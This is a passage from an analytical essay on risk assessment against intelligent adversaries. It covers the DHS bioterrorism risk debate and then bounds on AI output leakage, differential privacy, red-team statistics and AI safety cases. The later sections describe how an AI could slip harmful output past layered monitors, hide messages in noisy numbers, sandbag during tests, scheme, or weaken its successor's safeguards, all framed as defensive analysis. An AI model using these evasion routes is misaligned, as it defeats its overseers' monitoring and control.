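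Late detection can still deter an opponent who fears the consequences. A state has trade, alliances and a reputation to lose. It is much less clear what an AI would lose, particularly if it expects its developer to replace it within months. Until developers know more, they can't count on a 25 percent chance of detection to stop an AI from trying.

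## Has probabilistic risk assessment worked against intelligent attackers?

The design basis threat has no frequency attached, so a government can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on defending against anthrax or smallpox. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to make such choices. In 2006 it ranked biological weapons by risk using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method nuclear analysts use for accidents, and gave a probability to each decision a terrorist might make. Risk analysts were still arguing about this approach in 2011.

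### Twenty-eight agents on an event tree

A presidential directive of April 2004 required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. According to the National Academies, DHS completed the first assessment in January 2006 and published the report that October. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method, which covered 27 natural pathogens and one engineered agent, an anthrax strain that resists several drugs.

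The event tree began with a terrorist group's decision to attack. It then branched at the choice of target, agent and means of spreading it, and continued through production, release, detection and the medical response. Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied the probabilities, and computer models estimated the deaths at the end of each path. In simplified form,

risk from an agent = Σ (probability of path × deaths on that path)

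where the sum runs over all the paths that use the agent. DHS then divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so the published scores were shares of the whole.

### The committee's objections

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The council published its review as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its main criticism, in the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, was that the assessment's probability tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how many people an attack would kill.

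Parnell and colleagues used the September 11, 2001 attacks as an analogy. Experts would have assigned a small probability to the World Trade Center being the target and another to airliners being the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

If the small probabilities were estimated as though the attack were a random draw, they mislead in the same way as the inspectors' average miss rates did once the sender could choose kind 10. The multiplication itself is sound, since the small result would be correct if the small probabilities were.

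Attackers also look for weak links. The committee cited the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, in which terrorists checked in a bag in Malta on an airline with minimal security. Staff moved the bag to a second plane in Frankfurt and a third in London. Neither airport inspected it, because each assumed the airport of origin had done so.

The committee also objected that the scores showed only relative risk. An agent that scores 50 is twice as risky as one that scores 25, but nobody can tell from the scores whether that means ten expected deaths or ten thousand, or how much it would be worth spending to prevent them. The committee found mathematical errors too, and disease models more detailed than the data could support. It concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected these faults.

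### The department's defence

DHS (2008) disputed a draft of the report in a long technical review. DHS said that before the intelligence analysts supplied probabilities, they had discussed the terrorists' aims and how they make decisions, and had considered the likely consequences of each choice. A 20 percent probability for anthrax could therefore already account for terrorists choosing it for its effects. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had defended this possibility at a meeting in February 2007.

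The department also thought that the committee's alternatives overestimated terrorists, because they assumed an attacker who knows from the start which choices will lead to the most deaths. A biological attack has many steps with unintuitive effects, and even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the outcome. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody had.

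DHS admitted one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results. It also said that a simpler, parallel analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking. That is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on one complicated model, but both analyses could still be wrong about terrorists.

The final report kept the draft's advice against using the assessment but softened some of the wording. The draft said the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", while the final version says it "does not properly model" them. The draft also said that one of the committee's proposed models resolved all the major deficiencies, while the final version says only that it has the potential to.

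Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had polled risk analysts on the question for DHS. In 2010 they and three colleagues published a broader defence, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorists, earthquakes or machines.

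There is a good case for assigning probabilities to an attacker's choices. When an engineer gives a valve a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the valve may already have a crack, and the probability expresses the engineer's uncertainty about it. A terrorist group may likewise have already chosen its target, and an analyst who doesn't know the choice can still judge some targets likelier than others. An intercepted order for laboratory equipment would change the analyst's probabilities, just as an inspection would change the engineer's.

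### An attacker who does research

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker acts on what he knows, which may differ from what the defender knows. In their example, an attacker has two possible plans, A and B, which could be attacks on two ports. Both sides know that A has a 30 percent chance of success and B has a 60 percent chance. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants only to succeed.

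A defender has two ports, A and B, and a successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. Protecting one port heavily reduces the deaths there to 100,000, while protecting both lightly reduces the deaths at either to 200,000. An analyst who uses PRA in the usual way notes that an attack on B is twice as likely to succeed, assigns B an attack probability of 1, and recommends spending everything on B.

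Now suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, and he then attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The expected number of lives saved, compared with no defence, is

defend only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

defend both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives. Without the research, the attacker would always choose B and the split would save only 480,000 lives, so the analyst's recommendation would have been right. The research lets the attacker try A instead whenever B would have failed, and a defence concentrated on B does nothing to stop that.

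The defender's estimates of 30 and 60 percent are correct in both cases. Only the attack probabilities are wrong, and better data on the ports would not have corrected them. The defender needs to know roughly what the attacker can find out. If the research could only move B's chance of success to 40 or 80 percent, and A's to 25 or 35 percent, B would remain the better target whatever the attacker learned, and defending B alone would again be best.

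### Estimates that change the attack

Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the third. Whichever attacks the experts rank as most likely will therefore not happen.

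An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has little idea which attack would work may choose the one that the defender's analysts rank as most likely to succeed. Their ranking then predicts his choice correctly, but it would have done so even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

DHS originally classified its 2006 assessment as secret, but secrecy may not be enough to prevent both problems. An attacker may be able to infer the ranking from what the government buys, and the National Academies committee thought that large defensive investments could not be hidden effectively. The example of the two ports doesn't depend on a leak, because that attacker learns about the ports rather than the defender's analysis.

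### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Ezell and his colleagues used a common formula in homeland security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage a successful attack does. Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula in 2008. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), which he wrote with Brown, summarises his objections that the terms are poorly defined and that the formula leaves out correlations between them, which can reverse a ranking of risks. The formula also doesn't show how much risk a given amount of money would remove, which anyone dividing a budget needs to know.

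An invented example shows how a ranking can reverse. Security at site Y never varies. Site X has good guards half the time, when no attack could succeed, and poor guards the other half, when 80 percent of attacks would. Attackers watch site X and strike only when its guards are poor, with a probability of 20 percent.

| Site | Average threat | Average vulnerability | Product of the averages | True chance of a successful attack |
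|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 40% | 4% | 0.5 × 20% × 80% = 8% |
| Y | 10% | 60% | 6% | 6% |

If an attack would do equal damage at both sites, multiplying the averages ranks Y above X, although X is more dangerous. The missing 4 percentage points are a covariance, like the one between inspectors' misses.

The formula gives the correct 8 percent for X if the vulnerability is 80 percent instead of 40, since 10 percent times 80 percent is 8 percent. The 80 percent figure also fits the definition of vulnerability, which is the chance of success when an attack occurs. But an analyst can find that figure only by knowing how the attackers pick their moment. Brown and Cox make this point with an attacker who waits until his chance of success reaches some minimum, which makes the target's vulnerability depend on his patience. Suppose the chance on any day is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80 percent.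 An attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds half the time, while one who waits for an 80 percent day succeeds 80 percent of the time, after three days on average.

Data on past attacks can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox created a hypothetical record of 2,111 attacks of two types, carried out by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
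| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for both groups. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used it, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A. If the new defences pushed every attacker from A to B and each group's success rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 percent.

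The example doesn't quite fit Brown and Cox's view of attackers. Their elite attackers chose type A 1,000 times out of 1,011, although type B worked nearly twice as often. Well-informed attackers would do that only if type B took more resources or they rarely had a chance to use it, and in that case they might not switch so readily.

### Preparing for more than one kind of attacker

The defender may not know what the attacker can find out, so Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender does know. They call this list an uncertainty set. The defender then uses a form of robust optimisation to choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set.

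They give three possibilities for the two ports. In the third, the attacker can find out whether each plan will work, prefers A if both will, and doesn't attack if neither will. The expected deaths below follow from their figures.

| What the attacker can research | Chance he attacks A, B | Deaths if only A is defended | Deaths if only B is defended | Deaths if both are defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
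| neither plan | 0%, 100% | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| plan B | 40%, 60% | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| both plans | 30%, 42% | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| **Largest expected loss** | | 612,000 | 342,000 | **144,000** |

Defending both ports is the robust choice. Compared with protecting only B, it results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker cannot do any research, but it avoids 198,000 expected deaths if the attacker can research both plans.

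Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because an attacker who learns that neither plan will work gives up. In the third row, this holds only for the number of attacks. The chance of an attack falls to 72 percent, but every attack that still happens succeeds, and expected deaths are no lower than in the second row for a defender who protects both ports, and higher than in the first.

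### Defender, attacker, defender

An uncertainty set still contains probabilities of attack, but analysts can instead calculate the attacker's choice from his aims. Parnell and two co-authors did this in *Intelligent adversary risk analysis*. In their model, the defender invests first, the attacker chooses how to attack, and the defender then responds. The model still assigns probabilities to chance events, such as whether the release works, whether anybody detects it and how many people fall ill. Brown and two colleagues had written a similar three-stage model for the National Academies report.

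Analysts solve such a model backwards. For each combination of investment and attack, they work out the best response with the supplies that the investment would provide, because doctors can only give out a vaccine that somebody has already bought. Then, for each investment, they find the attack that does the most expected damage despite the best response. Finally, they choose the investment that makes this damage smallest.

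The two ports can serve as an example in which the attacker sees the defences, does no further research and wants to kill as many people as possible.

| Defence | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B | Attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| B heavily | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| both lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

If the defender protects port B, an event tree that fixes the probability of an attack on B at 1 would predict 60,000 deaths. But the attacker would see the defences, switch to port A and kill 300,000 people on average. If the defender instead used the light defence at both ports, the attacker could kill at most 120,000 on average.

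DHS's complaint about all-knowing terrorists applies to this model. The National Academies committee answered that a terrorist who wants something other than the most deaths will cause fewer deaths, so the defender does at least as well as the model predicts. The same holds for a terrorist who misjudges which attack is worst. The result is therefore a worst-case bound for the attacks in the model, but it doesn't show that the defender spent the money well. A defender could spend heavily against an attack that no real group could plan and have no defense against more likely ones.

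The model can also show which facts are worth hiding. If the ability to treat victims changes which attack does the most damage, the defender may gain by keeping that ability secret, so that the attacker prepares the wrong attack. Otherwise, secrecy has little benefit.

### Uncertainty about a deliberate act

The best general argument for keeping probabilities is a comparison between security and software reliability that Littlewood and Strigini made in 2004, before the dispute over bioterrorism. The software failures that a user sees over a year are uncertain, even though each has a definite cause, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of them the program will get wrong. Critics had once raised a similar objection to using probability for software, calling its failures "systematic" because a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time.

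They say the same of the word "deliberate", which describes the mechanism of a failure, meaning how a particular intrusion comes about. The owner of a computer system is interested in the process, meaning when and how often intrusions happen, and that stays uncertain. One possible measure of that process is the average time until the first successful intrusion.

Such probabilities often concern events that happen only once, so they express a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Littlewood and Strigini admit that some will be very hard to estimate. Recreational vandals are numerous and leave plenty of data, and forecasts of mass behaviour often succeed, but statistics are almost no help in estimating the probability of a single attack by a hostile government.

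No system is completely secure, so people who approve one must believe that it is "sufficiently" secure, and it is hard to say what that means without some notion of how likely a successful attack is. An explicit probability at least lets other people examine the reasoning behind the approval. Even inaccurate estimates may help compare two designs, if the comparison holds over a wide range of estimates.

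The worst-case models also depend on judgments about probability. Somebody has to decide which attacks to include, and leaving one out amounts to treating its probability as negligible. The chance events in Parnell's model need probabilities as well.

### The missing track record

Neither side could show that its method predicted attacks. Parnell and colleagues acknowledge that bioterrorism has been too rare to provide much data to test either method. Brown and Cox complained that nobody had shown that the threat formula did better than chance. They cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting for the claim that experts' probabilities for such events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

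In a letter to the journal, Ezell pointed to a military system for forecasting crises, whose standards were 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. Brown and Cox replied with a published evaluation of that system. A naive model could come close to those figures by relying mainly on the previous period's outcomes. It would usually be right, because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next, but it would miss the start and end of every conflict.

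Ezell also objected that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on a real problem with many agents and targets. Brown and Cox answered that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is correct, and their examples refute the claim that conditioning on the defender's knowledge is always good enough. But they can't show how often PRA gives misleading results in practice, or how large the errors are. Parnell and his co-authors demonstrated their model on invented data, so it has no record of success either.

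### Where the two sides agree

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Brown and Cox use probabilities for whether each attack would succeed, and say that expert judgement as such is not the problem. They object to guessing the attacker's choice when analysts could model what he may learn and how he would use it. DHS accepted most of the committee's recommendations and planned to explore decision models from 2009. Both sides can accept using probability to describe what the defender doesn't know about the attacker, provided that analysts then derive the attacker's choice from his aims and information.

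In the example of the ports, let r be the probability that the attacker can find out whether B will work, and suppose that otherwise he can't do any research. The expected deaths are

defend only B: (1 − r) × 60,000 + r × 180,000

defend both: (1 − r) × 120,000 + r × 144,000

The two are equal when r is 62.5 percent. Below that the defender should concentrate on B, and above it the split is better. An intelligence analyst may have useful evidence about r, such as whether the group has an informant at the port. Estimating r uses the analyst's knowledge much as Ezell and his colleagues wanted, while the attacker still chooses his target after doing his research, as Brown and Cox insisted.

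*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis, a later approach along these lines, as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. Game theorists often assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and options and knows that the other knows its own. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. The field still uses likelihood, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) includes it in its definition of risk.

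The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody has good evidence for a number like r. Ezell's side would ask experts for their best estimate and act on it. Brown and Cox would leave r unspecified and protect both ports, accepting 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing.

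## Which leakage limits hold whatever the sender does?

An operator who has no good evidence about what an AI knows can still limit how many bits it outputs or give it a fixed menu of answers, but neither suits an AI that writes software or explains medical results. Other methods can protect such an AI's outputs without multiplying the barriers' miss rates together, but each relies on some other assumption.

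### The best inspector sets the limit

If every inspector examines every output and any one of them can block it, a harmful item gets out only when all of them miss it. The joint miss rate therefore can't be higher than the miss rate of the best inspector:

joint miss rate ≤ min(QA, QB, …)

However closely the inspectors' mistakes are related, the share of harmful items that gets past all of them is at most the share that the best inspector misses. If three inspectors miss 10, 5 and 2 percent of harmful items, at most 2 percent get past all three. Multiplying the rates, which assumes independence, would give 0.01 percent. Without that assumption, the limit is 200 times as high, and the two weaker inspectors do not lower it.

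The limit by class of attack from Littlewood and Strigini gives the weaker inspectors some credit, since each may be the best at something. It takes the lower of the two miss rates in each class and weights it by how common the class is. But a strategic sender chooses both the class and the item within it. The operator therefore has to take the worst class instead of a weighted average, and replace each inspector's average miss rate for a class with its highest miss rate on any item in it, written sup θ:

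joint miss rate ≤ max over classes of min(sup θA, sup θB)

This holds because A misses any given item in a class with probability at most sup θA, and B misses it with probability at most sup θB, so the probability that both miss it is at most the smaller of the two. The sender's average success over any mix of items therefore can't exceed the bound for the worst class.

The following invented example has three classes of output, with each inspector's worst case in brackets.

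| Class of output | Share of past harmful content | A misses | B misses | Lower average | Lower worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| commands to other software | 50% | 1% (2%) | 10% (60%) | 1% | 2% |
| English text | 45% | 20% (100%) | 2% (5%) | 2% | 5% |
| text in other languages | 5% | 10% (30%) | 8% (40%) | 8% | 30% |

Overall, A misses 10 percent and B misses 6.3 percent. Multiplying these gives 0.63 percent, while Littlewood and Strigini's limit is 1.8 percent. If the sender can choose the class but not the item, the limit is 8 percent, and if it can choose both, the limit is 30 percent. Text in other languages made up only a twentieth of past harmful content, but it determines both the 8 and 30 percent limits. If the operator blocked such text, the 30 percent limit would fall to 5 percent.

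Worst-case figures are hard to obtain because testing random items gives only averages, but they can sometimes be worked out from a barrier's design. If it works as designed, a network filter that passes traffic only to ten approved addresses will stop everything sent elsewhere, whatever it contains. No comparable argument exists for a language model that reads free text, so the only safe value for its worst-case figure, sup θ, is usually 100 percent. The limit is therefore most useful for the parts of an AI's behaviour that simple rules can check.

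Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Against a strategic sender, every class therefore needs at least one barrier with a known worst case. They also recommend dividing classes by operating conditions, such as heavy or light network traffic, because an overloaded detector misses more. A sender that can overload the detector, as Crosby and Wallach did with Bro, can also choose the operating conditions.

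The limit applies to a single attempt. Over n attempts, the chance of at least one leak is at most n times the limit, again without assuming independence. A limit of one in a million keeps the chance of a leak to at most 1 percent over 10,000 attempts. With a limit of 30 percent, the bound exceeds 100 percent by the fourth attempt and no longer guarantees anything. The operator therefore has to cap the number of attempts as well.

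### Adding noise to what the AI learns

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one record in a database from the answers a program gives. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard definition. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in only one record. A program M that uses randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

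P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means that the output would have been almost as likely if that one record had been different.

Suppose an AI asks how many patients in a hospital database have a certain disease. One patient's record can change the count by at most 1. The program adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average, and whether a particular patient has the disease changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.105. An AI that started with even odds about her would be at most 52.5 percent sure after seeing the answer.

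The losses add up over several questions. Rogers and colleagues state the basic rule:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

| Questions at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | e^ε | Highest certainty from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

The rule holds even if the AI chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) describes an opponent who can choose the pair of databases, the question and the noise-adding program in every round. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) adds that assuming the programs are independent does not improve the limit. An operator can therefore use the limit without assuming independence.

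Answering 50 questions at ε = 0.1 gives very little protection, since 99.3 percent is close to certainty. A more advanced rule lowers the total ε from 5 to about 4.2 if the operator accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, but e^4.2 is still nearly 70. To keep the total at 1, the operator would have to answer each question with ε = 0.02, which would make each count wrong by 50 on average.

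An AI might also keep asking until it gets an answer it wants, so nobody knows the number of questions in advance. Rogers and colleagues handle this with a privacy filter, which cuts off access before the total loss exceeds a set budget. Under the basic rule, the filter only has to add up the losses so far, even if the AI chooses the ε for each question. Using the advanced rule in the same way can give an invalid limit, so a filter based on that rule needs a more cautious formula.

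All of this requires a trusted program between the data and the AI to add the noise. If the AI sees only the noisy answers, its text will reveal no more about one patient than those answers did, however it processes them. But if the AI reads the records itself and the operator asks it to add noise to its report, it can choose the noise to carry a message. It might write 1,203 instead of 1,200 to signal that a particular patient has the disease, and nobody could tell from the number. Differential privacy can therefore limit what an AI learns about a secret, but not what an untrusted AI writes about things it already knows, such as weapon designs in its training data.

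The definition also protects only one record at a time. If a company secret appears in 50 documents, removing it means changing 50 records, so a program with ε = 0.1 for one record guarantees only ε = 5 for the secret. Noise also can't be added to a password that the AI needs for its work.

According to the US standards agency NIST, large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully, but a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. In March 2025, NIST published advice on checking suppliers' claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues. An operator should ask a supplier for the total ε over the whole period of use, because a small ε per question means little without that total.

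### What failed attacks can prove

An operator can also hire people, or use AI models, to attack the safeguards. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If each had a 1 percent chance of success, 300 failures in a row would be unlikely:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that these attackers succeed less than about 1 percent of the time. With no successes in n attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

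| Result | Upper limit on success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 of 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 of 30,000 | 0.01% |

This method doesn't require an estimate of how the layers fail together, because the attackers face the whole stack at once. Like the NRC's mock attacks, it also gives a result closer to a worst case than random tests would.

The attempts must be independent of each other. If ten testers each have one idea and try it in 30 different wordings, all 300 attempts may fail for only ten reasons. Counting them as ten attempts raises the upper limit from 1 percent to 26 percent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Google DeepMind's tests of whether its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could act stealthily. The reviewers judged the tests to be less independent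 than their number suggested.

A limit of 1 percent per attempt still allows a 95 percent chance of at least one success in the next 300 attempts. To make a claim about a long campaign, testers should count each campaign as one attempt, which means 300 attempts take much more work.

The biggest weakness is that the limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the tested model has a 20 percent chance of completing each one:

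tested model: 0.2⁴ = 0.16%

more capable model: 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

The tested model would have a 62 percent chance of failing all 300 times, in which case the operator would correctly conclude that its success rate is below 1 percent. A later model that is three times as good at each step would succeed 81 times as often, or about 39 times in 300 attempts. No statistical correction can fix this, because the old results contain no information about how good the new model will be at each step. The operator has to repeat the test whenever a more capable model arrives, including when a model improves during training.

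In its published approach, Google DeepMind allows for some improvement between tests. It assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. The external reviewers objected that the developer is working to add many of the abilities that would undermine its safety case, because abilities such as situational awareness also make a model more useful.

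A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model recognises tests and holds back in them, but could succeed whenever it wanted. Such a model would fail all 300 attempts, so those failures can't lower the operator's estimate. If the model later tried to succeed, the safeguards would have at least a 5 percent chance of failing, and a million more failed attempts in testing would not change this. The operator would need a different kind of evidence, such as evidence from the model's internal workings. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had not proved the absence of sandbagging, and argued that testing a model from the outside isn't enough to justify a high-stakes deployment.

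### Arguing from design instead of from tests

A safety case can combine test results, design limits and other evidence, and doesn't have to reduce them to a single probability. Engineers in Britain's nuclear industry have used safety cases since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this tradition with the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed since 2024, and concludes that the AI versions leave out much of its method.

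Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because nobody found a problem when testing it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at its propellers are only one step. They want a safety case to start before development and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise, they warn, it may become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

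This objection is especially strong when the AI may be a strategic sender, because an AI that can change its behaviour in a test still can't change how its developers built it. If the developers remove information about weapons from the training data, the model has less to leak, whatever it does. Feakins and colleagues accept that developers can't remove all of it, given the amount of data.

Their own example shows the limits of the traditional method when safeguards are dependent. To reduce the risk from weapons knowledge, they suggest training on human feedback, then deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. An authorized person then accepts the remaining risk. They do not examine whether the two kinds of training would fail together, though a model that had learned to behave well only while observed might defeat both. They also cite a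 study in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The lower figure is an average over test scenarios, so a strategic sender could still scheme much more often in scenarios it chooses.

The tradition has less to offer on deliberate opponents because, as Feakins and colleagues note, safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. Their example hazards include deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and they assign controls to it during development, deployment and later monitoring. But listing an opponent as a hazard doesn't show how it would respond to the controls.

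British regulators also require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this rule for AI because multiplying even a tiny probability by an almost unlimited harm gives no useful number. But to apply the rule, the operator needs to know how much risk another safeguard would remove, which depends on whether the existing safeguards already catch the same things.

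### An argument from inability

Google DeepMind tried to make a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that didn't depend on the model's goals. It argued that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it was both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If this is right, the model can't cause such harm whatever it does.

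The structure of this argument doesn't need independence either. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has the necessary stealth and a 20 percent chance that it has the necessary awareness. The chance that it has both is at most 10 percent, the smaller of the two. Multiplying them would give 2 percent, but that would be unwise because a more capable model is likely to be better at both. The reviewer also has to allow for the possibility that harm doesn't require both abilities. If that has a 15 percent chance, then

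P(model can cause severe harm) ≤ 10% + 15% = 25%

The external reviewers challenged this last assumption by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case exceeds it and is enough to support their argument.

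Google DeepMind had also argued that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. The reviewers answered that AI systems work faster than people, produce more than people can realistically check, and are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. A company's 1,000 employees rarely all make the same harmful decision on the same afternoon, but 1,000 copies of one model might.

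They also described how one model could weaken the safeguards around its successor. A misaligned model that helps write monitoring software might leave a flaw for a later model to use, or staff might come to rely on AI so much that they stop checking its work. The barriers in an event tree for the later model would then already be damaged, so the failure rates measured in earlier tests would be too low.

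The review took six people about four person-months, with limited help from Google DeepMind. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, so some of the gaps may be excusable. They praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

The safety case can become a target. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-written documents can look coherent even if no person understands the system, and that attacks on the process of checking safety are a separate risk. If a strategic sender drafts its own safety case, the case is another output channel, and the people who approve it are that channel's inspectors. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose testing whether the decision-maker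 can explain the argument, predict what the system will do, and challenge and revise the case. They have designed such tests for two scenarios but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

Other researchers want to bring more of nuclear PRA into AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two proposals, mainly for estimating how much AI would help human criminals and terrorists.

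In one proposed method, analysts build scenarios by dividing an attack into steps and estimating how often attackers try it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. They then ask experts how much AI would change each figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyber attacks, using estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts.

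Most current models assume that the estimates for different steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues call this assumption "rarely justified", since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts think the AI is equally likely to have a 90 percent chance of success at every step or a 10 percent chance at every step. The average for each step is 50 percent.

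if the steps are independent: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

if one level of skill affects them all: ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

With 100 attacks a year, the first figure implies about three successes and the second about 30. The difference comes from a positive correlation that doesn't show up in the averages, as with inspectors that share a weakness.

The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each uncertain quantity to those it depends on. An analyst could add the AI's general skill to the diagram, connect it to all five steps, and get the 30 percent. But the network requires many estimates. A quantity that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts have little data for any of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists capturing such dependencies as an unsolved problem.

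Both proposals have more trouble with an opponent who adapts. Most existing models describe one likely attack against one assumed defence, but attackers and defenders respond to each other within hours. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop in which attack and defence affect each other. Analysts can repeat the whole network for each time period, but that multiplies the number of estimates again. They could also simulate the attackers and defenders individually, or keep replacing the model, but workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

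A more basic difficulty is that these models mostly give lower limits on risk. That may be good enough for choosing between two safeguards, but a leakage budget needs an upper limit. If analysts add up the risk from ten scenarios and get 0.2 percent a year, the true risk is 0.2 percent plus the risk from every scenario they left out. The difficulty is greatest for AI systems that escape human control, since there are no past cases to suggest which scenarios to include. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible events.

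Workshop participants favoured comparing results from several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of a risk but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, that may be enough for a decision. However, models that all leave out the adaptive opponent may give matching results because they share the same error, as Knight and Leveson's programs sometimes did.

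Using language models as experts adds another dependency. Jackson and colleagues call this circular, because the systems that give the estimates are built the same way as the systems being assessed. They may share the same blind spots, and more capable ones might adjust their answers if they recognise what the estimates are for. An operator who is worried about a strategic sender should therefore not let it, or a closely related model, estimate the sender's chance of success.

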